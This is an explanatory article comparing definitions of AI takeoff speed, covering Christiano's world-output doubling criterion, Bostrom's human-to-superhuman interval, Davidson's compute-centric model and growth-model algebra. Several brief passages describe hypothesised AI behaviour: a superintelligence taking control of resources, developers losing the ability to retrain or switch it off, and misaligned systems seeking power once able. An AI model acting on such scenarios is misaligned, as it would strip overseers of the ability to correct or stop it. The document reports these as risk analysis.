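# GDP-doubling and capability-jump definitions of AI takeoff speed

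## What AI takeoff is and why its speed is disputed

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from having a modest influence on the world to an overwhelming one. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), from the research project AI Impacts, defines it in nearly the same words. People who study the dangers of advanced AI disagree about how fast takeoff will go, which matters because the speed affects how much warning people will have and how many mistakes they could still correct. They also disagree about whether to measure speed by the growth of the world economy or by the abilities of AI systems, and the two measures can lead to different conclusions about the same future.

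Human-level AI is AI about as able as people across most cognitive work. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy defines it more strictly, as AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Davidson counts as cognitive any part of a job that a person could do remotely or that the brain does, so even a plumber's work includes some cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more able than people in nearly every domain, though authors differ on how much more able. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as greatly exceeding human performance in virtually all domains, and defines "strong superintelligence" as vastly exceeding the combined intellect of humanity. A takeoff that ends at strong superintelligence lasts longer than one that ends at the lower level.

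Much of the case for a short takeoff rests on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does research that produces better AI, which then does the research better. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow (recounted in Salvaggio 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

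Later work has made that inference conditional. According to the growth models in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the loop may not explode if new ideas become harder to find or if part of the loop becomes a bottleneck. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that ability can run to infinity by a fixed date only if the time per round of self-improvement falls rapidly towards zero. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years, and ability could in principle become infinite by then. But if no round can take less than a month, at most twelve fit into a year, and ability stays finite as long as each round brings a finite gain. Ord also describes a class of growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity, so a takeoff could be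 extremely fast without being an explosion in the mathematical sense.

A weak form of the loop already exists. In November 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated that benchmark scores at the AI company Anthropic had risen as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier pace. It attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance with coding. METR described this as substantially uncertain, and Salvaggio notes that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful. Opinion is split on where the loop leads. Naam, a futurist and novelist, gave a skeptic's account of it in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). Olson reported a warning from AI pioneers that the world is not ready for a rapid intelligence explosion in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (2026).

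The speed of takeoff matters because of alignment risk, the risk that powerful AI pursues goals its developers did not intend, with catastrophic results. A university handout, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, breaks Bostrom's argument for this risk into premises. One is that a superintelligence could take control of the earth's resources, including people. Another, the orthogonality thesis, is that a system's abilities do not determine its final goals, so a more intelligent system will not necessarily have better goals. Developers can retrain or switch off a weak system with bad goals, but they may lose that option at some point during takeoff. The length of the takeoff affects how much they can learn before then.

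### How the argument developed

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated takeoff speed in a long series of blog posts, now collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. "Foom" is slang for an AI that improves its own abilities very quickly. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) summarizes the two positions. Yudkowsky thought that once researchers began building human-like AI, extra computing power and the AI's own contributions would bring it to superintelligence in between a few hours and a few years, depending on where one starts counting. Hanson expected something closer to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, with many people improving many technologies and no single moment when the world changed.

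Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed largely over whether one project could leave everyone else behind, rather than over whether takeoff would be fast or slow. Hanson argued elsewhere that machine intelligence could make the world economy double in a matter of months.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* shifted attention to calendar time. It defined takeoff by the time between human-level AI and superintelligence, with classes that range from minutes to centuries. In February 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano moved the argument to economics in *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that people nearly always manage a slightly worse version of a technology before the full one, and that a slightly worse version of incredibly powerful AI would itself transform the world, so growth should speed up visibly before it becomes extreme. Alexander reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three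 chance.

Yudkowsky replied by granting that weaker systems would come before stronger ones, but he denied that their economic effects would be proportionate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He gave the example of the Wright brothers, whose earlier prototypes were not simply aircraft that flew 80% slower. He expected world economic growth to stay near 5% a year until the world abruptly ended.

Matthew Barnett, who wrote on AI forecasting, noticed that people arguing for "slow" or "fast" takeoff often meant something different from what he had assumed, and in 2020 he compiled a catalogue of about ten meanings. Several concern who is ahead in AI development. In Yudkowsky's "hard takeoff", a single system becomes too powerful for the world to control, while Hanson's alternative is growth spread fairly evenly over many projects. Eric Drexler takes a similar view to Hanson's, expecting AI to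 come as a collection of specialized services, with self-improvement spread across a whole industry. The catalogue also has an entry for "individual" versus "collective" takeoff.

Barnett also listed economic definitions, including Christiano's criterion and Tobias Baumann's "soft takeoff", which depends on how quickly autonomous AI systems' share of economic activity rises. He coined "no takeoff" for the belief that economic growth will never reach a very high rate, perhaps 30% in a year. Superintelligent computers could still exist in such a world, so an economic definition of takeoff can differ greatly from a technical one.

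The remaining entries are about the path of the technology and include Bostrom's clock time, Ray Kurzweil's smooth exponential curves, and an "event horizon" beyond which present models of the future break down. Barnett's own "continuous takeoff" means progress in line with extrapolation from the past. He conceded that this depends on the period chosen, since a forecaster who extrapolated from the eighteenth century would have badly underestimated the nineteenth.

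### Arrival, duration, continuity and concentration

Much of the confusion comes from conflating four questions: when powerful AI arrives, how long the transition lasts, whether progress is continuous, and whether one project pulls ahead of the rest. CeSIA, a French center for AI safety, makes similar distinctions in its textbook and adds the question of how similar the various AI systems are to each other.

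AI timelines are forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive, and they are logically separate from how long takeoff lasts. Someone may expect human-level AI in 2060 and superintelligence a week later, or human-level AI next year followed by decades of slow improvement. In Davidson's model, though, earlier arrival tends to come with a shorter takeoff. He measured takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could readily automate all of them. His middle estimate was that training AI to do all the tasks would take about 10³⁶ arithmetic operations with 2020 methods, and he gave even odds that takeoff would last under three years. In his summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he wrote that those odds would rise to about 70% if the requirement were 10³¹ operations. Part of the reason is that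 with a lower requirement, the largest training run will use only a small share of the world's AI chips when takeoff begins, so a developer can get much of the remaining way to full automation just by using more chips.

Continuous progress, meaning progress without a sudden break from the earlier trend, can still be very fast. Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal publishes a paper about it. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society. At this constant rate, the whole climb from 5 to 200 takes less than three and a half years. Smooth AI progress could therefore still leave little time to respond.

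Concentration is about whether one company or country gets far ahead. It is somewhat related to speed, because a six-month lead matters little when six months bring small improvements, but might be decisive when they bring progress that used to take decades. Still, as Hanson's position illustrates, very rapid change can be widely shared, and one project could dominate even a long transition.

### Two definitions of takeoff speed

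Under the output definition, takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles in one year, and fast if the one-year doubling happens without an earlier four-year doubling. Under the capability definition, takeoff speed is the time AI takes to go from human-level to superhuman ability. Christiano's criterion is the main example of the output definition, and Bostrom's is the main example of the capability definition.

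World output, or gross world product, is the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year. Its doubling time is the number of years it takes to double at its current growth rate. For a yearly growth rate g, written as a decimal, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g). Because growth compounds, an economy that grows 3% a year doubles in about 23 years rather than 33. Alexander puts the world economy's present doubling time at roughly 25 years, which implies growth of a little under 3% a year.

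| Yearly growth | Doubling time | Growth in output over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 23 years | 1.3-fold |
| 9% | 8 years | 2.4-fold |
| 19% | 4 years | 5.7-fold |
| 41% | 2 years | 32-fold |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024-fold |

Even the "slow" case under the output definition is drastic. If world output doubles in four years, it grows by an average of about 19% a year, more than six times today's rate, and growth then becomes faster still.

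Two people can therefore both predict a "slow takeoff" and expect different futures. Suppose one forecaster thinks AI will take forty years to go from human level to superintelligence, while the economy never grows faster than 5% a year. That is a slow takeoff in Bostrom's sense, and it would give governments decades to pass laws and researchers decades to test each generation of systems. A second forecaster expects world output to double in four years and then again in one, with superintelligence arriving eight months after human-level AI. That is a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense, but all of it might happen within one parliamentary term. If both forecasters say that a slow takeoff makes alignment easier, they are probably making different claims.

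Whether people expect a slow or fast takeoff also affects how they prepare. Alexander describes the usual reasoning that a slow takeoff would make the danger obvious in advance and let developers experiment on weaker systems, so the useful work is building the capacity to influence governments and companies. A fast takeoff would require a technical solution worked out beforehand, without trial and error. This reasoning assumes that the chosen measure of takeoff changes early enough for people to act on it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that AI abilities could jump inside laboratories before companies deploy the new systems widely, so that an intelligence explosion would happen faster than outsiders could observe. In the scenario of *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, by contrast, AI improves gradually for years but remains too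 small a part of the economy to affect total output much until it is close to transforming the world, when growth suddenly jumps.

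## Takeoff measured by how fast world output doubles

Christiano's criterion is a prediction. In the wording that AI Impacts quotes, he expects "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling, and so on.

The word "complete" means that the four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins. Suppose world output stays at 100 for three years and jumps to 200 in the fourth. It has doubled over four years, but only because of the one-year doubling at the end. If overlapping intervals counted, nearly every one-year doubling would bring a four-year doubling with it, and takeoff could hardly ever be fast. AI Impacts therefore rules out overlap, as does *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a paper from the research group Center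 on Long-Term Risk.

If growth only ever speeds up, takeoff is slow when output at least doubles in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins. In a slow takeoff, the doubling time can therefore fall by up to a factor of four from one doubling to the next.

In his essay, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discuss at length, Christiano has in mind "continuously accelerating hyperbolic growth". In such growth, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. If the fraction is a half, output might double in eight years, then in four, two and one. Both of Christiano's clauses then hold, and a two-year doubling separates the four-year doubling from the one-year doubling. If the fraction is a fifth, a one-year doubling immediately follows a five-year doubling, and takeoff is fast.

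A third possible outcome is that world output never doubles in a single year. Growth might level off at 30% a year, for example. Output would then double in under three years, but the one-year doubling that is supposed to follow would never happen. It is better to count this outcome separately than to call it slow.

The third outcome also covers some catastrophes, depending on how output is counted. Yudkowsky, who expects ordinary growth until the world ends, told Christiano that if an AI consuming the solar system over a few days counts as a one-year doubling, he would happily argue that no four-year doubling will come first. On that reading, he predicts a fast takeoff. If output stops counting when people die, his forecast contains no one-year doubling. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* allows for the first reading by including output "as measured by AIs" after humans are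 gone.

The wording doesn't exclude recoveries either. If a war halved world output and it recovered within four years, that would count as a four-year doubling, even without AI. Similarly, when Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed betting on whether world output would grow 10% in a year, Yudkowsky wanted to exclude growth that only made up for a pandemic.

### What the criterion was meant to capture

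Christiano chose output because he thought the main disagreement was about the world before superintelligence. In the fast scenario he described, weaker AI systems may matter somewhat, but far less than superintelligence, and growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. In the slow scenario, weaker AI has already transformed the economy by the time the most powerful AI arrives. The four-year doubling is a test for that earlier transformation.

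Yudkowsky thought too many things would have to happen for the test to be met. Someone would have to build AI useful enough to double the world economy but not general enough to end the world. Companies would have to adopt it widely despite regulation, and the four years would have to pass without anyone building anything much more general. He could imagine one odd route, in which a group used persuasive language models to talk voters into open borders and more housing, and the resulting migration and construction doubled world output. That would satisfy the criterion, which includes all extra output, whatever it consists of and whether or not AI produced it directly.

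"Slow" is also a confusing name for Christiano's idea. He wrote that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky objected that the impact comes sooner only relative to superintelligence, and that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect large effects later, counting from the present. Raemon, in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* (2024), argues that if useful AI comes early, it can help build better AI for longer, so a takeoff that is "slow" in Christiano's sense might reach the same end point in less calendar time. Raemon prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp". They fit the criterion better because it compares one doubling time with another and sets no minimum length for the whole process.

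### Historical precedents

In 2020, AI Impacts checked whether a fast takeoff in this sense would have any precedent. It generalized the criterion to any number of years, n, and looked for cases in which world output doubled in n years without having doubled earlier in 4n years or less. It used estimates of gross world product from Wikipedia, most of which come from a 1998 series by the economist J. Bradford DeLong that starts in one million BC. For each date, AI Impacts calculated how long output had taken to double, then looked for a doubling before that one began that had taken at most four times as long.

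It found two apparent exceptions:

- Between 4000 and 3000 BC, output doubled in 1,000 years, though it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000.
- Between 10,000 and 4000 BC, output doubled in 6,000 years, with no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000. This period includes the beginning of agriculture, around 9000 BC.

The Middle Ages were nearly a third case. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 and had not doubled in the 1,200 years before. The case does not qualify, however, because output had already doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200. Output also fell between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later growth was recovery.

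The ancient figures are weak evidence because nobody measured world output in 4000 BC, and the estimates are so far apart in time that an error in one could create or remove an exception. AI Impacts regards the 10,000 BC case as the less certain one because the records are so sparse, so it checked that case by extrapolating from the growth just before it. Output had taken 15,000 years to rise by $0.6 billion. At that pace, the $1.8 billion needed for a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years, well over the 24,000-year limit, but this calculation depends on a few very uncertain numbers. According to a May 2020 note on the page, the spreadsheet behind the results was also temporarily wrong.

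If the results are roughly right, a fast takeoff would be the first such acceleration in about 5,000 years. Even the Industrial Revolution passed the test, because the doubling time shortened gradually enough. This is some reason to expect a slow takeoff. But the beginning of agriculture probably failed the test, and it is one of the few events in history that might be comparable to the arrival of human-level AI.

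### Adding AI output to human output

We can't learn from history how quickly AI would have to grow to make takeoff fast, but Christiano gave a simple model for this in a reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*. He had sketched it in his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, describing total output as x + y, with y growing faster than x. In this model, the pace of takeoff depends on how long AI takes to double its impact around the point where it overtakes people. He guessed that this doubling would take about a year, rather than weeks.

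The model treats AI as a perfect substitute for people, so world output is just human output H plus AI output A. (Christiano's reply at one point calls it the "perfect complements" model, but this is a slip for substitutes.) Let AI output grow by a factor of g each year, so that g = 3 means it triples, and hold human output constant for now. World output is H + A today and H + gA in a year. It doubles over that year if

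H + gA = 2(H + A), which gives A = H/(g − 2).

If AI output triples each year and human output stays constant at H, the first one-year doubling of world output begins when AI produces as much as people do. Over that year, AI output grows from H to 3H, so world output grows from 2H to 4H. World output takes longer to double before then because growth speeds up as AI becomes a larger part of the economy.

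The other half of the test is to look back four years. World output at the start of the one-year doubling is H(g − 1)/(g − 2). Four years earlier, AI output was smaller by a factor of g⁴, so world output was H + H/((g − 2)g⁴). Takeoff is exactly on the boundary if the later figure is twice the earlier one:

g − 1 = 2(g − 2) + 2/g⁴, or g⁴(3 − g) = 2.

The relevant solution is g ≈ 2.97. If human output grows by 3% a year instead of staying constant, it contributes to the four-year doubling, and the boundary rises to about 3.2. This is why Christiano says the question is roughly whether AI output more than triples each year.

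The table compares a world where AI output grows 2.5-fold each year with one where it grows fourfold. Human output stays at 100 throughout, and the first one-year doubling begins in year 0.

| Year | AI output, g = 2.5 | World output, g = 2.5 | AI output, g = 4 | World output, g = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 5.1 | 105.1 | 0.2 | 100.2 |
| −3 | 12.8 | 112.8 | 0.8 | 100.8 |
| −2 | 32 | 132 | 3.1 | 103.1 |
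| −1 | 80 | 180 | 12.5 | 112.5 |
| 0 | 200 | 300 | 50 | 150 |
| 1 | 500 | 600 | 200 | 300 |

With g = 2.5, A has to reach 100/0.5 = 200 before output can double in a year. Over the previous four years, world output has nearly tripled, from 105.1 to 300, so takeoff is slow. With g = 4, the one-year doubling begins when A reaches 100/2 = 50. Over the previous four years, world output has risen only from 100.2 to 150, so takeoff is fast. Two years before the one-year doubling begins, AI has added only 3% to the economy, much as the post that Christiano was answering suggested.

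A slow takeoff in this model may still come with little warning. With g = 2.5, the first four-year doubling ends when AI output reaches about 105, and the one-year doubling starts only eight months later.

The third outcome also appears in the model. If AI output at most doubles each year, world output can never double in a year, because the human part of the economy isn't doubling. One reply to Christiano described AI output doubling annually and taking world output from $100 trillion to $200 trillion in 2033. That would require AI to be producing the entire $100 trillion already, with people producing nothing.

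In this model, the companion clause, that an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year doubling, is a separate prediction. The algebra is the same with g² in place of g, so the clause holds only if g² is below about 2.97, or g below about 1.72. If human output grows 3% a year, the limit on g is about 1.9. But a one-year doubling requires AI output to more than double each year, so no constant rate of AI growth in this model can produce both this sequence and a four-year doubling before a one-year doubling. Hyperbolic growth can produce both. Someone who expects both clauses to hold must therefore expect growth to build up earlier than in the simple model, for instance because AI adds more to the economy while it is still weak.

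### Why takeoff may be slower or faster than the model

When Christiano wrote the reply, he thought AI output was growing more than threefold a year. At that rate, the model alone predicts a fast takeoff, but he gave several reasons why the actual takeoff might be significantly slower.

One is complementarity, meaning that people and AI working together may produce more than the sum of what each would produce alone. This raises output while AI is still weak, so more of the growth comes before the one-year doubling. Suppose, for example, that world output is (√H + √A)², which equals H + A + 2√(HA). The last term is the gain from working together. With AI output growing fourfold a year, the one-year doubling still begins when A reaches 50, but world output has by then risen about 2.7-fold in four years, so takeoff is slow. The boundary moves from 2.97 to about 5.6. This formula assumes a lot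 of complementarity, since it doubles the plain sum when people and AI are equally productive, but Christiano thinks even modest amounts would slow takeoff significantly.

He gave perhaps a 30% chance that complementarity from "horizon length" would by itself make takeoff unambiguously slow. Horizon length is the length of the tasks an AI system can handle. If AI can do tasks that take hours but not projects that take months, people can still add a great deal by planning and directing the longer work.

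The case against this relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that limits how much a process can speed up when only part of it gets faster. If people still do a tenth of the work at their old pace, even infinitely fast AI can make the whole process at most ten times faster. Automating that tenth too removes the limit, so much of the value of AI might arrive only with full automation. For this reason, one participant in the discussion thought complementarity was low enough to ignore, but said slow takeoff would seem likely if they changed their mind about that. Christiano found such arguments plausible but expected at least some complementarity.

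The need for capital could also slow growth. AI research requires computers and large experimental training runs as well as researchers, so doubling labor will not double the results. Researchers also get in each other's way, so twice as many people can't finish the same work in half the time. Christiano doubted that any one of these obstacles would make takeoff slow, but together they raise the pace of AI progress that a fast takeoff would require.

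His last reason for a slower takeoff was investment. Part of AI's recent growth has come from rapidly rising spending, which is hard to sustain once companies spend tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. If transformative AI comes after spending levels off, AI output may be growing more slowly by then.

However, AI labor may go mostly into AI research, a field where only a small minority of people work. Christiano thought it plausible that, even in ten or twenty years, AI research would employ the equivalent of only millions of people. If half of all AI labor went into it, progress could speed up noticeably once AI matched the work of millions of people, rather than billions. In the model, g would rise while A was still around a thousandth of H. If g rose to 10 at that point, the first one-year doubling would begin about two years later, when world output had grown by only an eighth.

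High wages would reduce this effect. Christiano expected AI researchers to earn at least ten times the typical wage, and perhaps a hundred times, so AI systems doing the same work would count for more in world output. But he doubted that payments to AI companies could rise fast enough to become a large share of the economy before transformative AI arrived.

AI output may also accelerate because each additional AI becomes more valuable. Christiano thought that adding AI systems brought very small economic returns when he wrote, but that these should eventually be at least as good as the returns from adding human workers. If so, even steady technical progress would make A grow increasingly fast before transformative AI. The prospect of those returns could also attract investment more quickly, especially if transformative AI is close.

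### How likely a fast takeoff is

In his reply, Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%, while his probability of a sudden jump kept falling and was now below 10%, depending on the exact definition. These changes are compatible because most of the fast takeoffs he now expects are close to the boundary. In the simple model, AI growth of 2.9-fold a year raises world output by a factor of 2.08 in the four years before the one-year doubling, and growth of 3.1-fold raises it by a factor of 1.89. The first takeoff counts as slow and the second as fast, although the two worlds are nearly the same. Christiano has therefore moved further from Yudkowsky's view, though someone who hears that he has become more confident in "fast takeoff" could easily conclude the opposite.

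Forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, have been similarly divided. On *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2018), they gave a 57% chance in 2025 that the four-year doubling would come first. They gave 61% to the companion clause in *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022), though only 45 people had answered that question. On a third question, they put the chance of any four-year doubling before 2050 at 43%. That is hard to reconcile with the 57%, since the first question is due to be settled at the start of 2050 and a slow takeoff requires a four-year doubling. Many forecasters probably answered the first question on the assumption that a one-year doubling would happen eventually, which leaves out the third outcome. The groups answering also differed, with more than 200 people on the first question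 and 92 on the third.

Christiano's biggest uncertainty was how much revenue AI would earn before it became transformative. If revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars a year, he thought slow takeoff very likely. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the answer would depend heavily on how one valued speculative investments in AI.

Christiano also conceded that the same events would probably count as fast under some measures of output and slow under others, depending mainly on how AI research is valued relative to other mental work. One natural method values human mental work equally in every field. He called this a fair test of his prediction, though not the most charitable one. A more charitable method imagines alien accountants who value everything on Earth by its future benefits, discounted to the present. They would give AI research enormous value in the years just before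 it transformed the world, so measured output would start to climb earlier. Christiano thought a fast takeoff fairly unlikely by this measure.

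## Takeoff measured by the time from human-level to superhuman AI

Bostrom measures takeoff speed by the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, regardless of economic output. He calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days.

A two-year takeoff is moderate by Bostrom's measure, but it could be either slow or fast under Christiano's output definition. Suppose AI reaches human level at the start of 2030 and superintelligence at the start of 2032. If weaker AI had already helped world output double between 2026 and 2030, and output doubled again during 2031, takeoff would be slow. If the economy grew 3% a year until 2032 and then doubled within a year, takeoff would be fast.

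### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Bostrom analyzed the length of takeoff with an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the AI, including any effort by the AI itself. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort each unit of improvement takes.

In a simple example, human level is 100 on some scale of intelligence and superintelligence is 1,000. Human researchers supply 20 units of effort a year, and recalcitrance is 1, so each unit of effort raises the AI by one point. If people do all the work, the AI gains 20 points a year and takes 45 years to go from 100 to 1,000.

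Suppose the AI also contributes effort equal to a fifth of its own level. At human level it adds 20 units a year, as much as all the human researchers together. Beyond this point, which Bostrom calls the crossover, it does most of the work of improving itself. An AI at level I gains 20 + I/5 points a year, which is 40 at the start and 220 by the end. The climb takes about 8.5 years.

Recalcitrance may also rise as the easy improvements run out. If it equals I/100, it rises from 1 at human level to 10 at superintelligence. The AI still contributes more effort every year, but its yearly gain falls from 40 points to 22, and it takes 36 years to reach superintelligence. The table also includes a case where recalcitrance falls as 100/I.

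| Recalcitrance | Years from 100 to 1,000, people only | Years from 100 to 1,000, people and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 45 | 8.5 |
| Rising with the AI's level | 248 | 36 |
| Falling with the AI's level | 11.5 | 3 |

When AI does much of its own research, takeoff is moderate if recalcitrance stays constant and slow if it rises. Recursive self-improvement alone therefore doesn't make takeoff fast. If recalcitrance falls, the AI's level would become infinite after about three and a half years, but the climb to 1,000 is still moderate by Bostrom's standard. Fitting the 8.5-year climb into one day would take about 3,100 times as much total effort at every level.

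Bostrom expected optimization power to rise steeply, because a promising project would attract money and researchers, and the AI's own effort would then grow with each improvement. He also thought recalcitrance might be low around human level, since a new system could benefit from resources it had not yet used, such as the text of the whole internet or much more hardware bought by its owners.

But developers have good reason to use such resources earlier. They have already trained AI heavily on internet text, and the supply is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress past 2028, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). One could reply that weaker systems can't make full use of these resources, perhaps because they read too poorly. That reply requires a sudden jump in reading ability, which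 would itself need explaining.

The equation also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. In the constant case above, the AI's level rises faster every year. On a logarithmic scale, the same history shows progress slowing while effort grows rapidly, so recalcitrance appears to rise. The elapsed time is 8.5 years on either scale. This is an advantage of defining takeoff by elapsed time, provided people agree on which systems count as human-level and which as superintelligent.

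### Where the interval starts and stops

Definitions of "human-level" often give different starting points for takeoff, because AI is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. If takeoff starts when AI first outperforms people at any task, it began with the pocket calculator. If it starts only when AI matches people at every task, AI will by then be far ahead at nearly all of them, and takeoff may be almost over. Chan and colleagues consider it possible that AI will become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it does so generally.

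AI Impacts' *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* distinguishes a machine that matches human abilities at any price from one that does so for what a person would cost. The first could come years earlier and would matter much less economically, but people often imagine both arriving together.

The endpoint has the weak and strong senses described earlier: far better than people in nearly every domain, or far better than all of humanity combined. One imagined history shows how much these choices matter:

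- In 2030, AI matches a typical software engineer at programming.
- In 2032, it can do any cognitive task as well as a professional, at a hundred times the cost.
- In 2034, it can do the same at the cost of a person.
- In 2035, it far exceeds the best people in nearly every domain.
- In 2040, it far exceeds humanity's combined abilities.

Takeoff lasts one year when measured from human-level AI that costs the same as a human to the weaker superintelligence, or three years if the starting point ignores cost. It lasts ten years when measured from the programming milestone to the stronger superintelligence, which puts it on the border between moderate and slow.

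Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticized both ends of the interval in comments on Christiano's 2018 essay. He thought human-level intelligence was a bad concept. He also thought the weaker sense of superintelligence set too high a bar for an AI to begin improving itself, and too low a bar for a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to take control of the world. The stronger sense seemed arbitrary to him because people care about that advantage instead. He preferred to ask, for example, whether an AI could match an average engineer's technical abilities in at least one complicated real-world field.

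In his shorthand, his institute's view was that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, would destroy or save the world within five years of being developed. This version measures the time until AI has a particular effect on the world, rather than until it reaches a level of ability. The effect is what people worry about, but its timing depends on what the AI does and how people respond, as well as on the AI's abilities.

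### Davidson's capability takeoff

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Davidson measures takeoff as the time between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them, instead of using a single human-level threshold. He calls this capability takeoff and distinguishes it from impact takeoff, the growth of AI's actual effect on some part of the world. Capability takeoff begins when an AI could do 20% of tasks, even if nobody has yet put it to work.

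He expected capability takeoff to last about three years. If AI is aligned, he thought its use would take about ten years to grow from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%, mainly because of deployment lag. If AI is misaligned, he expected impact to grow faster than capability, since AI systems might try to take power as soon as they realized they could.

His start and end points could refer to tasks in the whole economy or only to tasks in AI research. He gave probabilities for both, assuming that AGI arrives by 2100:

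| Length of takeoff | Tasks in the world economy | Tasks in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | about 25% | about 10% |
| Under 3 years | about 50% | about 30% |
| Under 10 years | about 80% | about 70% |

Both columns are Davidson's forecast of the same future. Takeoff looks shorter when measured across the economy because Davidson expected AI research to be easier to automate than most work. By the time AI could do 20% of the economy's tasks, it would already be doing a larger share of AI research, so progress would be faster at the start of the measured period.

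The main parameter in his model is a gap in effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. His best guess was that AI able to do every task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of all tasks. He thought effective compute would probably grow more than fivefold each year during takeoff, and might grow a hundredfold. Developers would cross the gap in 5.7 years at fivefold annual growth, three years at about 22-fold, and two years at a hundredfold.

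Part of that growth would come from AI. Davidson guessed that AI would already be speeding up AI research by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.8 at the start of takeoff, and that this effect would increase as AI took over more tasks. In simulations, this feedback shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

The compute gap could be far smaller than 10,000-fold. Davidson points out that human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains. Tripling both an AI model's size and its training data takes roughly ten times the compute. If a chimpanzee-like AI could not do 20% of human work, a tenfold gap might separate it from an AI that could do all of it, and fivefold annual growth would close that gap in only 17 months.

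But AI may do many tasks using strengths that people lack, such as vast memory and constant attention, and these strengths may not help with other tasks. Davidson suggests that people have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people farmed, by methods that brought them no closer to automating everything. The chimpanzee comparison leaves out this possibility because it treats intelligence as a single scale.

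Bostrom's interval begins about where Davidson's ends. Davidson separately estimated that Bostrom's interval would last less than a year unless people chose to go slower, which he thought they should. He expected it to be this short mainly because an enormous amount of AI labor would be available for AI research once AI could do every task.

With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), compute and algorithms have both improved faster than he assumed, and updated versions of the model give middle estimates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

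### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in December 2027. Its model divides the climb into five milestones:

| Milestone | Ability |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Can replace an AI project's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Can replace all human AI researchers, with judgment equal to the best of them |
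| Superintelligent AI researcher | Is ahead of the project's best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Matches or beats the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work |
| Superintelligence | Is ahead of the best people by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The group usually measures takeoff from the automated coder to superintelligence. The starting point is lower than Bostrom's, because a system could take over all coding while still being worse than people at many other tasks. The end point is far below the combined ability of humanity.

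Even these definitions leave some room for interpretation. Suppose the best researcher gets four times as much value from an experiment as the median one, and a superintelligent researcher surpasses the best by twice the gap between those two. The superintelligent researcher would get 10 times as much value as the median if the gap is measured as a difference, and 64 times as much if it is measured as a ratio.

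The main parameter in the takeoff part of the model is how quickly AI improves at research taste, which means choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from them. Once AI writes all the code, faster coding helps less and less because compute limits how many experiments the project can run. Further progress depends on learning more from each experiment. The speed of takeoff therefore depends partly on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

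The group tests this race by holding compute and coding fixed after AI research is fully automated and checking whether each doubling of research speed takes more or less time than the one before. With Eli Lifland's median settings, each doubling takes 20% longer, so if the first took six months, the sixth would take 15 months. In the earlier model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last, so the sixth would take one month. The doublings speed up in 38% of the new model's simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in the earlier model.

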